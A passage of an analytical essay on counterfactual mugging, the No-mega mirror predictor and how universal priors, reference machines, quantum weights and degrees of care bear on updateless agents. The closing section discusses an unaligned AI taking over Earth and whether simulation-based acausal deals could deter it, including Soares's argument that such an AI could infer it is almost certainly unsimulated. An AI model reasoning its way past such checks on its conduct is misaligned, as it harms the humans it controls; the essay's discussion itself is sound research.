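The writer also repeated the post's comparison with ignoring the heads world after seeing tails. According to the commenter, the two cases differ because heads and tails have equal prior weight, whereas No-mega has much less than Omega.

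In a later comment, the same person supposed that No-mega takes only 100 extra bits. Its weight would then be about 8 × 10⁻³¹ of Omega's, still far too little to matter. But both figures are illustrations, and the first counts some material twice, because Omega's own heads world already involves how you would respond to a request that is never made. Given a program for that world, a short addition would make the predictor pay refusers instead. The commenter is still right that No-mega has to refer to another being's game, while Omega refers only to its own. The extra reference might take a few bits or a few hundred.

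Hutter lists a general result that applies here. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + a constant.

Exchanging payers and refusers twice restores the original world, so the inequality holds in both directions. The lengths of the two descriptions therefore differ by at most s, the length of the exchange program plus a constant, and the ratio between the weights lies between 2^(−s) and 2^s. If s is 20 bits, No-mega could have anywhere from about a millionth of Omega's weight to about a million times as much.

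No-mega's description contains Omega's, so a short program can extract Omega's rule from it. By the same inequality, Omega could take slightly more bits to describe than No-mega, because the extraction program also takes some bits, but not many more.

The commenter compares Omega with one No-mega, but the agent's decision depends on the total weight of all No-megas. These could differ in how much they pay, when they appear and other details. If 2^100 varieties each took 100 more bits to describe than Omega, together they would have as much weight as Omega.

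Another of Hutter's results limits this total. If a short program maps many descriptions to the same x, their combined weight equals the weight of x up to a constant factor. If x is Omega's rule and the program extracts it from every predictor that refers to Omega, then those predictors together can outweigh the rule by at most that factor, however many varieties there are.

Hutter uses this result to show that, under the universal prior, describing the possibilities more finely or more coarsely changes their weights by at most a constant factor. This is a great improvement on the four lists above, where subdividing No-mega could make its share as large as one liked. But the constant factor could be 2 or 1,000, and in Nesov's puzzle a 1% difference in weight can change whether one should pay.

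### How small a difference matters

Suppose that Omega's description is g bits shorter than that of a No-mega which also tosses a fair coin, and that there are no other predictors. The refusal-rewarding world then has 2^(−g) times the weight of the payment-rewarding one. With a reward of R and a cost of c, paying is better if this ratio is below the break-even value of 1 − c/R, which means that

g > −log₂(1 − c/R).

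For a cost of $100, this gives the following thresholds:

| Reward | Break-even ratio | Gap needed in Omega's favour |
|---|---|---|
| $101 | 0.0099 | 6.7 bits |
| $110 | 0.091 | 3.5 bits |
| $200 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| $1,000 | 0.9 | 0.15 bits |
| $10,000 | 0.99 | 0.015 bits |

With Nesov's reward of $10,000, Omega needs an advantage of only 0.015 bits. With a reward of $110, which barely exceeds the cost, it needs about 3.5 bits, so it must have more than 11 times the weight of No-mega. If the reward is $100 or less, no advantage is large enough. If No-mega pays every time instead of only after heads, as in the 2020 table, each threshold rises by exactly one bit.

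Program lengths are whole numbers of bits, so two shortest programs can't differ by 0.015 bits. If each world's weight comes from its shortest program alone, Omega and No-mega either have equal weights, and the agent keeps its $100, or have weights that differ by a factor of at least two. A one-bit advantage for Omega makes paying better for any reward above $200, while a one-bit advantage for No-mega makes refusing better whatever the reward. Under another standard definition, every program that generates a world contributes to its weight, so fractional gaps are possible. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the two definitions are equivalent but not necessarily equal. "Equivalent" here means the same up to a constant factor, which is again too loose to settle the puzzle.

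Nobody can calculate which gap is correct, because K is not computable. You can find shorter descriptions of Omega by searching for programs, but no general method will tell you when you have found the shortest. Even if the best known description of Omega is ten bits shorter than the best known one of No-mega, someone might still find a shorter one for No-mega.

### The choice of reference machine

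Even an agent that could compute K would have to choose a universal machine. The invariance theorem guarantees that changing the machine alters K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, roughly the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. Hutter regards 100, and perhaps even 2^30, as a reasonable size for such a constant. Constants of this size hardly matter for long sequences of data, but they matter a great deal when the question is whether one description is a fraction of a bit shorter than another.

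The choice of machine can change the sign of the gap as well as its size. Suppose that on machine U, Omega's description is five bits shorter than No-mega's. Another machine, W, runs any program exactly as U would and then swaps the two predictors in the result. The program that produced Omega on U produces No-mega on W, and vice versa, so on W No-mega's description is five bits shorter. W is also universal, and the invariance theorem applies to both machines. Each machine can be defined as the other plus a final swap, so the extra step doesn't show that W is more artificial than U.

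Leike and Hutter show how far one can take this kind of construction in their study of AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward under a universal prior. Their results contain a close counterpart to the objection about mirror worlds, although AIXI differs from an updateless agent in two ways. It conditions on what it observes, and the worlds it considers respond to its acts rather than to predictions of its policy.

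Suppose the agent lives for m steps and has two possible acts at each step. Leike and Hutter construct a machine whose programs all begin with m extra bits, one for each step. Wherever the bit is 1, the machine reverses the agent's act before passing it on to the world that the rest of the program describes. All strings of m bits have the same length and therefore the same weight. So for every world in which an act leads to a reward, there is another with the same weight in which the opposite act leads to that reward. All policies therefore have the same expected reward.

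This prior makes the objection exactly true. Even the cost of paying gives the agent no reason to refuse, because reversing the acts also reverses the costs. But Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural. Its shortest program is longer than m bits, and it must be designed for an agent with a particular lifespan. If the agent lives longer, the result no longer holds.

They also construct universal priors that, instead of making all policies equally good, make any chosen computable policy the best. Such a prior gives nearly all of its weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives it no reward ever again once it deviates. AIXI will then follow the policy unless it expects very little reward from it. Experience won't correct the mistake, because this world looks completely normal to an agent that never deviates.

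One could dismiss these constructions if there were a natural choice of machine. Müller (2009) looked for one in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, starting from the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. He imagined universal computers randomly emulating one another and asked how often each would come up in the long run. These frequencies would have given each machine a weight, but Leike and Hutter report that no such stable distribution exists. They also consider accepting only machines that can emulate a reference machine, and be emulated by it, with short programs, but they point out that this only shifts the problem to choosing the reference machine.

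Someone who thinks mirror worlds should have equal weights could make symmetry a requirement. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) does something similar when it measures agents' intelligence by their performance across all computable environments. It pairs environments that reward agents with duals that punish them, and proves that some universal machines treat the two symmetrically. Under such a machine, an agent that ignores its rewards has an intelligence of exactly zero. The paper recommends symmetry conditions to narrow down the choice of machine. An updateless agent could adopt a machine that is symmetric between Omega and a No-mega with the same coin toss, and it would then refuse to pay because of the $100 cost. But choosing that machine would build the equality into the agent's prior, so its refusal would not be independent evidence that the worlds deserve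 equal weight.

A stricter response is to accept only conclusions that don't depend on the choice of universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) does this for a theory built on the universal prior, counting a statement as one of the theory's predictions only if it holds for every universal machine. By that standard, the prior supports neither "Omega outweighs No-mega" nor "they have equal weight", so it doesn't determine whether to pay.

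### Why updateless agents are especially sensitive

The commenter who said that an updateless agent might do almost anything, depending on its prior, added that the prior matters much more for such an agent than for one that follows causal or evidential decision theory. The commenter also thought that results about how well the universal prior learns are much less helpful for an updateless agent.

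Those results explain why the choice of machine is usually a minor concern. Hutter shows that the total error of predictions made with the universal prior has a bound proportional to the length of the true world's description. If an unlucky choice of machine makes that description 300 bits longer, the bound rises by a fixed amount, however much data the agent collects. With a few bytes of data, the choice of machine might determine the prediction, but with enough data the evidence does.

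This reassurance depends on the agent conditioning on the evidence. An updateless agent doesn't do this, so the relative weights its prior gives to the heads world and the No-mega world affect its calculation no matter what it has seen. In this respect it is even worse off than AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad universal prior can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, but that making it explore more alleviates the problem. Exploration can't help an updateless agent that Omega has just asked for $100, because the agent can't visit a world where No-mega pays people for refusing.

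Some participants in the 2020 thread hoped to narrow the range of answers by asking which priors are reasonable. The commenter who proposed the 2,000-bit calculation suggested that closeness to the universal prior is a good test. The post's writer agreed that one might argue for Omega on grounds of simplicity, but thought the argument would be hard to make rigorous. The commenter's test would rule out giving No-mega half the weight merely because it is one of two names on a list, but it would not rule out machine W. Two updateless agents could make the same observations and calculate without error, using machines that differ only in the final exchange of predictors, and yet one would pay Omega while the other kept its $100.

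## What meeting one predictor says about its opposite

In Nesov's puzzle you have met Omega but not No-mega. A commenter under the 2020 post thought this gave you much better reason to believe that Omega would have rewarded you in another world than that No-mega would have. The commenter suggested a policy of cooperating with beings you have good reason to think exist, either in your own universe or in one close to it. Under this policy, once you learn that Omega exists, you act as though you had always been committed to cooperating with it.

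When Omega speaks to you, you learn that the predictor is Omega and that the coin landed tails. The table below gives the value of each policy for agents that condition on different parts of this information. It uses the weights from the 2020 post, which are a quarter each for Omega with heads and Omega with tails, and a half for No-mega.

| What the agent conditions on | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
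|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| The predictor is Omega | $4,950 | $0 |
| The coin did not land heads | −$33 | $6,667 |
| Both facts | −$100 | $0 |

An updateful agent conditions on both facts. According to the post, it then stops counting both the heads world and No-mega's world, so it has no reason to pay and there is no incentive for No-mega to cancel. An updateless agent conditions on neither fact and counts both worlds. The premise that makes the trade attractive therefore also requires the agent to count the mirror world.

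Only the agent that remembers Omega but forgets how the coin landed prefers to pay, and that preference assumes that meeting Omega rules out No-mega. Nesov's stipulation that nothing else in reality depends on your answer guarantees this. Without it, the same world could contain both predictors. If the chance of that is q, the agent weighs an expected gain of $4,950 from Omega against an expected loss of $10,000q from No-mega, so it should pay only if q is below 0.495. Meeting one being that pays based on predictions might even make it more likely that there are others.

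### How an updateless agent can act as if it had updated

The 2020 post's writer asked whether favouring Omega because you have seen it breaks the rule against updating. The commenter replied with an example. Suppose an agent faces a red button, a green button and a sign. Its prior gives 75% to a world where the sign offers $5 for pressing the red button, and 25% to a world where the sign offers $5 for pressing the green one. The agent sees the sign that offers $5 for green.

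If the agent had to pick one colour for both worlds, it would pick red, which is worth $3.75 on average against $1.25 for green. But its policy can depend on the sign, and pressing the button that matches the sign is worth $5 in both worlds. So when the agent sees the green sign, it presses green, just as it would if it had updated. It still gives the red-sign world three times the weight of the green-sign world, but what it does when it sees the green sign has no effect in the red-sign world. The updateless blackjack player looks at the cards in hand for the same reason.

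Yudkowsky similarly writes, in a comment on Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, that learning for an updateless agent means reacting to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but adds that agents with different priors will want to react differently, and that no rule independent of their beliefs can settle which of them is right.

The commenter under the 2020 post argued that Omega and No-mega are like the two signs, and that once you have met Omega, you have a lot of influence over what it does in the heads world but none over worlds with No-mega. The post's writer replied that you do influence the No-mega world, because your single decision about whether to pay Omega after tails affects your winnings there as well as in both of Omega's worlds.

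Suppose the red-sign world in the button example also contains a predictor that gives B dollars to anyone who would press red in front of the green sign. When the agent sees the green sign, pressing green adds 0.25 × $5 = $1.25 to the value of its policy, and pressing red adds 0.75 × B. If B is more than $1.67, the agent presses red and gives up the $5. No-mega works like this added predictor. The commenter then accepted that the prior completely determines what an updateless agent does here, and turned to the argument that No-mega takes longer to describe.

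### Forgetting the coin but remembering Omega

Nesov defended forgetting the coin but remembering Omega by arguing that it gives the agent a problem it can solve. People who discuss the mugging usually take this position without comment. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski (2024) notes that Omega tells you in the story that the coin landed tails, but anyone who presents the problem to an updateless agent gives it a prior with even odds. He considers the step from a story to a sensible prior extremely important and worth studying in its own right.

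The objection to this position is that it sets aside only the evidence that would stop the agent from paying. If you set aside the result of the toss, you need a reason not to also set aside the fact that you met Omega.

The 2020 post agreed that you should pay if Omega is a known being that simply hasn't visited you yet. In that case, there is a time when you know about Omega but don't know how your coin will land, and you can commit to paying then. People often add to Newcomb's problem that society has watched the predictor for years and never seen it make a mistake. Demski gives such details more importance than the many readers who treat them as scene-setting, because they help explain how an agent could have acquired the prior that the problem assumes. Nesov's puzzle doesn't include any such history of the predictor.

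A commenter on Soto's post proposed a general rule that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on their observations, so that they never have a motive to avoid thinking. Soto answered that the two kinds of information aren't sharply distinct, and that other agents might still try to gain by ignoring what they had calculated. The commenter thought the distinction clear enough once one has specified the agent's prior and the channel through which it observes. Even if the distinction is clear, the rule doesn't favor Omega over No-mega. The agent learns by observation both that Omega exists and that the coin landed tails, so it sets both facts aside and No-mega keeps its full weight.

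*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, describes an agent that does not condition on its observations but does revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered. It then works out what prior it should have had from the start and follows the policy that is best under that prior. If you had never imagined anything like Omega, meeting it would add Omega to your prior. But merely hearing about No-mega would add No-mega too. If you then decide that No-mega should have had half the weight all along, refusing becomes the better policy.

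This makes the agent open to manipulation, as Macé and colleagues show with a game of Chicken. Alice and a predictor can each dare or swerve, and the predictor moves first, after working out how Alice will respond. Alice scores 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. She plans to dare whatever happens, so the predictor swerves. But a crazy predictor that always dares could also exist. If Alice gives it a probability above one tenth, she does better to swerve when she sees a predictor dare. Suppose she would think of the crazy predictor only if she saw a predictor dare. A normal predictor can then make her think of it by daring, and she will swerve.

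In the same way, someone who wants you to refuse Omega could tell you about No-mega. Macé and colleagues consider an agent that ignores a new possibility whenever considering it would make the agent exploitable. They prefer an agent that considers the possibility and can be exploited, because the agent that ignores it can end up following a policy that looks bad by its own revised prior.

### Thinking of the deal too late

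Some people accept that an agent should often act as it would have committed itself to act, but make an exception when the mugging comes as a surprise. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, considers an agent that first thinks about the mugging when Omega tells it that the coin landed tails. If it had thought about such games earlier, it would have turned itself into an agent that pays, because that was profitable in advance. But now it knows that paying will bring it nothing. In Armstrong's view, the agent was lucky to learn this before committing itself, and it has no reason to pay now.

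Armstrong replaces the coin with arithmetic. Omega asks you for money because 17 × 19 = 323, and says it would have rewarded you if the product had been different. You may not know at first whether the equation is right, and you could commit to paying before you check it. Armstrong thinks it is clearly better to do the multiplication. He says the same of things you could work out with a little thought, such as a detail from a favourite book.

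Armstrong's argument applies only to someone who has never considered the mugging before. Anyone who has read about it has had time to adopt a policy, but a person who adopts one in advance has normally met neither predictor and so has to consider No-mega as well as Omega. Both the heads world and No-mega's world count if you think of the deal before meeting anyone, and neither counts if you first think of it after hearing about the coin. Armstrong's reasoning favours paying despite a No-mega of equal weight only if you learn about Omega before you learn about the coin.

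Armstrong mainly argues against a much broader deal, in which agents honour a bargain with everyone who might have existed in their place. Suppose Omega tells you there was a 50% chance that someone with radically different values would have been born instead of you. Under this deal, you would owe those values some support, since their holder would have supported yours. Armstrong objects that there was never a time when you existed and could have profited from the agreement, so it is like insurance that always arrives too late. He makes an exception if worlds in which you never existed are real and you care about what happens in them, because trading with their inhabitants would then be ordinary acausal trade. The same exception would make No-mega relevant again if its world is one of the real ones.

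### When the predictor asks on both sides of the coin

In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Omega flips a coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands, and the reward depends on whether you would have paid after the other result. An updateful agent that has seen tails might treat its response to heads as already settled and refuse, to save $100. After heads it would refuse for the same reason. It therefore gets nothing whichever way the coin lands, while an agent that always pays is sure to gain.

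*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* changes the amounts to make refusal look worse. Omega tosses a coin, predicts what you would do if the coin had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then tells you the result, explains the rules and asks for $1. After you decide, it opens the envelope and, if it predicted that you would have refused, does $1 million worth of damage to you.

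One commenter on the post was happy to refuse, reasoning that the other result never happened, so the person who would face Omega in that case doesn't exist and no one could suffer the punishment. Others pointed out that the commenter had just announced a policy of refusing in both cases. Omega would predict this correctly, and the damage would happen in the real world. An agent's response to the coin result that didn't happen determines what happens to it in the real world, so it can't ignore that result here merely because it isn't real.

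It is less clear that the agent has to forget how the coin landed. In a discussion of the original version, one critic argued that you can pay purely to benefit yourself in the world you are in. You reason the same way after heads and tails, so if you pay now, Omega will have predicted that you would have paid in the other case too. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes an updateful agent that could reason like this. It conditions on all its observations, but treats its choice as logically determining its general policy. That agent cooperates with its twin in a prisoner's dilemma, and would pay here if it expected to respond the same way to heads and tails. It would still refuse in the counterfactual mugging, where Omega asks for money only after tails.

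The defender of the puzzle accepted much of this and proposed asking for $200 after tails instead of $100, so that the agent could no longer assume it would make the same choice in both cases. The defender suspected that the agent would then have to compare whole policies. But the agent might not have to, because the argument for refusing is the same at either price, and an agent that notices this can still expect to make the same choice in both cases.

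The refined version also tests whether an agent should remember meeting Omega. Suppose Omega and No-mega have equal weight, and No-mega does $1 million of damage to anyone who would pay Omega. The expected loss is then $500,000.50 for always paying and $500,000 for always refusing. A fully updateless agent refuses because this saves 50 cents on average. If it then meets Omega, it suffers $1 million of damage whether the coin lands heads or tails, and it knows this when it refuses. An agent that remembers Omega but forgets the coin would pay $1 and suffer no damage.

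So in this game, anyone who meets Omega is better off having remembered it. That isn't true in the original mugging, where someone who pays after tails is $100 poorer. In both games, remembering Omega also leaves an agent worse off in the worlds where No-mega appears, and a fully updateless agent counts that loss in full.

### Letting older observations count

Work on partial updating has continued since the 2020 exchange. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, covers approaches that let an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. That description doesn't specify which probabilities should change, and that is the question that matters for No-mega.

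In his 2024 essay, Demski argues that an updateless agent needs some way to stop imaginary worlds from determining its behavior forever. He imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance to life on Earth and a 50% chance to Lizard World, where the inhabitants greatly reward anyone whose policy is to behave updatefully. If the reward is large enough, the agent refuses counterfactual muggings on Earth to secure the reward in Lizard World. With Nesov's amounts, and Omega certain to play its game on Earth, the reward must exceed $4,950. The lizards are in effect a No-mega with a more general rule. The agent never reduces the weight it gives Lizard World, however long it lives on Earth.

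A commenter on the essay objected that the lizards would matter only if they outweighed the "anti-lizards" that penalise the same behaviour. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem, but didn't think it likely that everything would cancel. He expected an updateless agent with a broad prior to often be influenced more by other possible worlds than by what it knew about its own.

A possible remedy, which Demski calls "Eventual Learning", is to let observations count after a delay. At time t, the agent follows the policy that is best according to the beliefs it would have had at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit. If the delay is ten weeks, then in week 30 the agent reasons from what it had observed by week 20 and treats later observations as an updateless agent would. Every observation eventually counts, so a world that conflicts with the evidence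 loses its influence over time.

Demski considers an Omega that returns every week and asks for another $100 over the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought you $10,000 for every week in which you would have paid after tails. An updateless agent that accepts the first offer accepts all the others, because it judges each one by the same prior odds. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth payment. The agent with the ten-week delay stops paying in week 11, when the beliefs it uses first include the result of the toss.

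If Omega instead tosses a new coin each week, the agent's beliefs include Omega's first visit by week 11 and many visits later on, but never the latest toss. The agent therefore uses what it knows about Omega without using the toss, and it has a reason for treating them differently because one fact is old and the other is new. It will eventually pay if Omega's visits make No-mega unlikely enough, even if its original prior gave No-mega half the weight. This is what Demski wants from an agent that faces repeated muggings with independent coins. But the delay doesn't help at a first meeting, where both facts are new and No-mega still has its original weight.

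One objection to any such scheme is that an agent that expects to update later has a reason to rewrite itself now to prevent the update. Demski replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent wouldn't rewrite itself too, and that a broad prior contains so much nonsense that a sensible agent wouldn't want to be bound by it forever. He isn't sure that Eventual Learning is a requirement of rationality, and offers it mainly to show that an updateless agent can fail to learn.

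He also sketches an alternative in which possible worlds bargain with one another, so that a fair coin need not give each side equal say. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will ask for $100 five times, all on the basis of one toss. Instead of adding up the money you would have after heads and after tails, you maximise the product of the two amounts. If you pay n times, the product is

(500 − 100n) × (500 + 10,000n),

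which is highest when n is 2. Demski calls the analysis hand-wavy, and notes that the tails world gains nothing from the mugging, so it would agree to pay only as part of some larger bargain.

The same method handles a mirror world differently than adding up the amounts does. Suppose there is a third world of equal standing, in which you also start with $500 and No-mega gives you $10,000 for each request, out of five, that you would refuse. The total across the three worlds is $51,500 − $100n, so an agent that maximizes the total never pays. The product of the three amounts is still highest when you pay twice.

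## Counting worlds: equal counts, physical measure, simulations and degrees of care

The simplest impartial way to weigh possible worlds is to count each one once. Suppose there were 500 worlds where a predictor rewards people who would pay Omega, and 500 mirror worlds where a predictor rewards people who would refuse. The rewards would cancel, leaving only the $100 cost of paying. But if the rewards can be any size, there are infinitely many possible worlds, and counting them gives no definite proportion of one kind to the other.

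Let P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on be the payment-rewarding worlds, and R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on their mirror worlds. If we list each world next to its mirror, as P₁, R₁, P₂, R₂ and so on, then in the long run half the worlds on the list reward payment. If we instead list two P worlds for every R world, as P₁, P₂, R₁, P₃, P₄, R₂ and so on, two thirds of them do. The second list still includes every world exactly once, because there are infinitely many of each kind. On the first list, the ratio of refusal-rewarding to payment-rewarding worlds is 1, which is above Nesov's break-even value of 0.99, so refusing is better. On the second, the ratio is one half, so paying is better.

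Both lists contain the same worlds, and in both, every P world has a mirror. So even if every world that rewards payment has a mirror, the two kinds need not have equal weight.

Giving every world the same weight directly doesn't work either. The weights on an infinite list of worlds must add up to 1, but equal weights add up to infinity if each is above zero, and to zero if each is zero. Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) raises this difficulty for anyone who thinks all possible worlds are real and is unsure which one they are in, because before observing anything they seem to have no reason to favour one world over another.

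The LessWrong post *PSA* (2026) proposes adding up everything that happens in every possible world, without weighting the worlds. It draws on work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses hyperreal numbers, in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. This helps with one part of the problem. If there are H worlds of each kind, where H is infinite, and H worlds in which Omega asks for money, then paying is worth H × $9,900 in total and refusing is worth H × $10,000. In the usual arithmetic of infinite sets these totals are equal, but in the hyperreals the total for refusing is larger.

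The method still requires the number of worlds of each kind, and the post concedes that an infinite sum of this sort depends on the order of its terms. The two lists above would therefore still give different answers. The post suggests that the only principled order might come from a universal Turing machine, which would bring back something like the universal prior, along with the arbitrary choice of machine.

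One way to count infinitely many people in a single universe, known as expansionism, is to start from a point and count outward through space and time. According to a comment on Carlsmith's *On Infinite Ethics*, even this relies on facts about how our universe happens to be structured. Possible worlds have no distances between them, so they can't be counted outward in this way.

### Branches and squared amplitudes

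Physics supplies weights for some collections of worlds. In the many-worlds (or Everett) interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum event with several possible outcomes leaves a branch for each outcome. Each branch has a number called an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the branch's weight. The weights add up to 1. If two outcomes have amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are 0.64 and 0.36, which match the frequencies that experimenters observe when they repeat such an event many times.

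Suppose a quantum event with these amplitudes decides whether Omega or No-mega comes into existence. Each then tosses a fair quantum coin and gives rewards only in its heads branch. Omega's heads and tails branches have weights of 0.32 each, and No-mega's have 0.18 each. Paying is worth 0.32 × $10,000 − 0.32 × $100 = $3,168, and refusing is worth 0.18 × $10,000 = $1,800. You should therefore pay, even though each Omega branch has a mirror-image No-mega branch.

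The mirror branch wins only if its weight is at least 99% of the weight of Omega's heads branch, which means that its amplitude must be at least 99.5% as large. The sign of the amplitude makes no difference, because the weight is the amplitude squared, and amplitudes of opposite sign cannot cancel once the branches have stopped interfering.

Counting branches instead of squaring amplitudes gives a different result. Each of the four branches counts for a quarter, so refusing is better by $25, as it was when Omega and a coin-tossing No-mega had equal weight. But the number of branches is unstable. If somebody in No-mega's heads branch measures one more particle, that branch divides in two. Two of the five branches then reward refusal, so refusing is worth $4,000 and paying only $1,980. With squared amplitudes, the two new branches have a weight of 0.09 each, which still adds up to 0.18, so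 the values of paying and refusing stay the same.

A commenter on *PSA* argued that counting can't replace probabilities even in simple cases, such as a biased quantum coin. The coin produces two worlds whose weights may not even be in a simple ratio such as 70 to 113. The post's author replied that a quantum multiverse is one mathematical structure and that nobody should cut it into two unequal pieces and call them equal. Instead, one would add up whole universes but use the physical weights inside each. The commenter found this two-level approach a little unsatisfying, because the universal prior handles both levels in one step.

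Philosophers have long argued about whether squared amplitudes are probabilities. Price's *Probability in the Everett World* describes two standing objections. The first is that the Everett interpretation can't make sense of probability, since every outcome happens. The second is that it can't explain why the probabilities should follow the squared amplitudes. One defence starts from an observer who has made a measurement but hasn't looked at the result, and so doesn't know which branch they are in. According to this argument, if the probabilities the observer assigns to the branches shouldn't depend on remote parts of the universe, they have to match the squared amplitudes. In another defence, the agent knows that all the branches will exist, and the squared amplitudes are the degrees to which a rational agent cares about its successors in each.

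Whichever side is right, the physical weights are less decisive than they seem. They apply only to branches of one universe, and a No-mega might exist only under different laws of physics. They also don't support paying in Nesov's own puzzle, because his coin lands tails in nearly all branches. If you used squared amplitudes alone, you would pay only if heads had a weight of at least about 1%. Below that, you would refuse even if no possible world contained a No-mega.

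### Weights as degrees of care

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers four things that the prior weights might mean. Three of these are beliefs about which single world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds you are in, and measures of how real each world is, sometimes called "reality fluid". On these three readings, someone who says that Omega's world and No-mega's have equal weight could be mistaken. But it is hard to see what would show the mistake, because prior weights are supposed to represent total ignorance. Dai argues that even the universal prior doesn't represent total ignorance, since anyone who inspected it could tell which Turing machine was used to define it.

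On the fourth reading, all possible worlds are real and the weights represent how much you care about each. The calculation stays the same, but Dai leans towards this reading because it is the most tolerant of arbitrariness, as it isn't odd for values to rest on no further evidence.

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has defended a version of this view in which no world exists more than any other. He imagines creatures that evolve in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes step by step according to a simple rule. He hopes they will survive a crisis, and still hopes so after learning that nobody will ever run the simulation. If the rule took millions of bits to describe, he would still hope they survive, but much less strongly. He cares about worlds according to their simplicity, so he acts just as he would if he believed the universal prior, but he doesn't believe that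 simple worlds are more real.

One critic replied that people are no less important for living under uglier laws of physics. Dai suggested a way to keep the weights without ranking people by their physics. Every possible program is written as an endless string of zeros and ones. Concern is divided equally between strings that begin with 0 and strings that begin with 1, then each half is divided equally by the second digit, and so on. A simple world needs only a short opening sequence, so a larger share of the strings produce it. Each string gets equal concern, and simple worlds count for more because there are more copies of them.

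If the weights are degrees of care, whether a mirror world cancels an incentive depends partly on how much the agent cares about each world. Suppose two agents agree about what every possible world contains and about every predictor's rule. One cares equally about Omega's heads world and a No-mega world with the same coin toss, so the incentives cancel and it refuses to avoid losing $100. The other cares half as much about the No-mega world, perhaps because its description is longer, and it pays. Neither has overlooked anything, so they couldn't resolve their disagreement by arguing about what exists.

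A commenter on Dai's post asked why, in that case, we shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes the way we want. The reply was that people don't care only about such worlds, and that changing the weights to feel better would be like changing your utility function so that everything has infinite value. Someone convinced that all possible worlds are real probably wouldn't start spending all their money on lottery tickets. By the same reasoning, you can't escape the No-mega problem by announcing that you don't care about worlds with No-mega in them, unless you find that you really don't care about them.

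David Matolcsi thinks there is little special reason to care more about simpler worlds. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), he suggests that we could just as well rank worlds by how dramatic they are, and give half of our concern to the most dramatic, a quarter to the next, and so on. Under this scheme, no two worlds get the same weight, so a single world and its mirror never cancel exactly. If Omega's heads world ranked just above No-mega's, it would have twice the weight and you should pay, whereas you should refuse if it ranked just below.

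Matolcsi estimates that only about 0.1% of his concern goes to worlds because they are mathematically simple. The rest goes to worlds he cares about for other reasons, such as their beauty or goodness. He still thinks he should act mostly for the sake of simple worlds, because the world around him looks simple and he has very little idea how his acts could benefit the others. He estimates that about 99% of his influence is in simple worlds, though he admits he more or less made the numbers up. This gives him a reason to ignore strange beings whose wishes he can't guess, but not No-mega, whose rule is known.

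Matolcsi also distrusts any weighting that follows a fixed formula. If a place in the universe counts for more when it is easier to describe, a civilisation could gain weight by building the largest obelisk in existence, because "the people by the largest obelisk" is a short description. A No-mega could use the same trick to outweigh an Omega that started with equal weight. He would use judgement to rule out such cases, but then the weights also depend on judgement.

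*PSA* objects that the caring view seems unmotivated, because what is probable, or what exists, shouldn't depend entirely on our preferences. This objection is stronger for quantum branches than for the prior weight of No-mega. Someone who doesn't care about the branch where a quantum coin lands tails will still lose bets on the coin about half the time. No such record could ever build up about the prior weight of No-mega, so there is less reason to deny that this weight is a matter of preference.

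### Ten planets for one

In 2024, Matolcsi and the AI researcher Nate Soares argued about how much weight to give an acausal offer described in Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), which traces the idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson. Suppose humanity builds a superintelligent AI that shares its values, and comes to control a large part of the universe. Humanity then simulates many civilisations that are about to build AI, realistically enough that a newly built AI can't tell the simulations from reality. If an AI takes over a simulated world but leaves the humans there undisturbed on their planet, its simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, it gets at most a server to run on.

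An AI that takes over the real Earth has to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. By sparing the humans, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. Matolcsi considers this basically the same as acausal trade between worlds where humanity keeps control and worlds where it doesn't.

Soares had already raised a problem that comes from physical measure. Giving humanity a 20% chance of keeping control doesn't mean that it keeps control in 20% of the branches that start from the present. The outcome may already be settled in nearly all of them, even if we don't know which way. Soares also pointed out that the weights of branches shrink very quickly. If success were 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away, the branches where humanity succeeds would have a weight of 2^(−75), or about 3 × 10⁻²³. The survivors could then hardly buy one star for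 the branches where humanity fails, even with everything they owned.

Matolcsi didn't believe the chance was that small. He also saw no reason to start from the present instead of, say, 200 years ago, when more of the future was still open. A commenter in a related discussion thought the trade doesn't need quantum branches, as long as the AI is roughly updateless and has a reasonable prior. An updateless AI can count a world where humanity kept control even if physics had ruled it out from the start, just as Nesov's agent counts heads after a deterministic coin has landed tails.

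Soares had another objection, which doesn't depend on how often humanity succeeds. The simulators don't know exactly which AIs took over elsewhere, or what those AIs want, so they have to guess. Let N be their uncertainty in bits, so that they are in effect choosing among 2^N equally plausible AIs. If an AI gives probability p to being in the real world, Soares argued, it should give only about

p × 2^(−N)

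to being in a simulation, because the simulators would have had to pick this AI out of all the others. Unless they run an exponentially large number of simulations, the AI can be almost certain that it is real, and the simulators can't afford to pay ten planets to each of exponentially many AIs.

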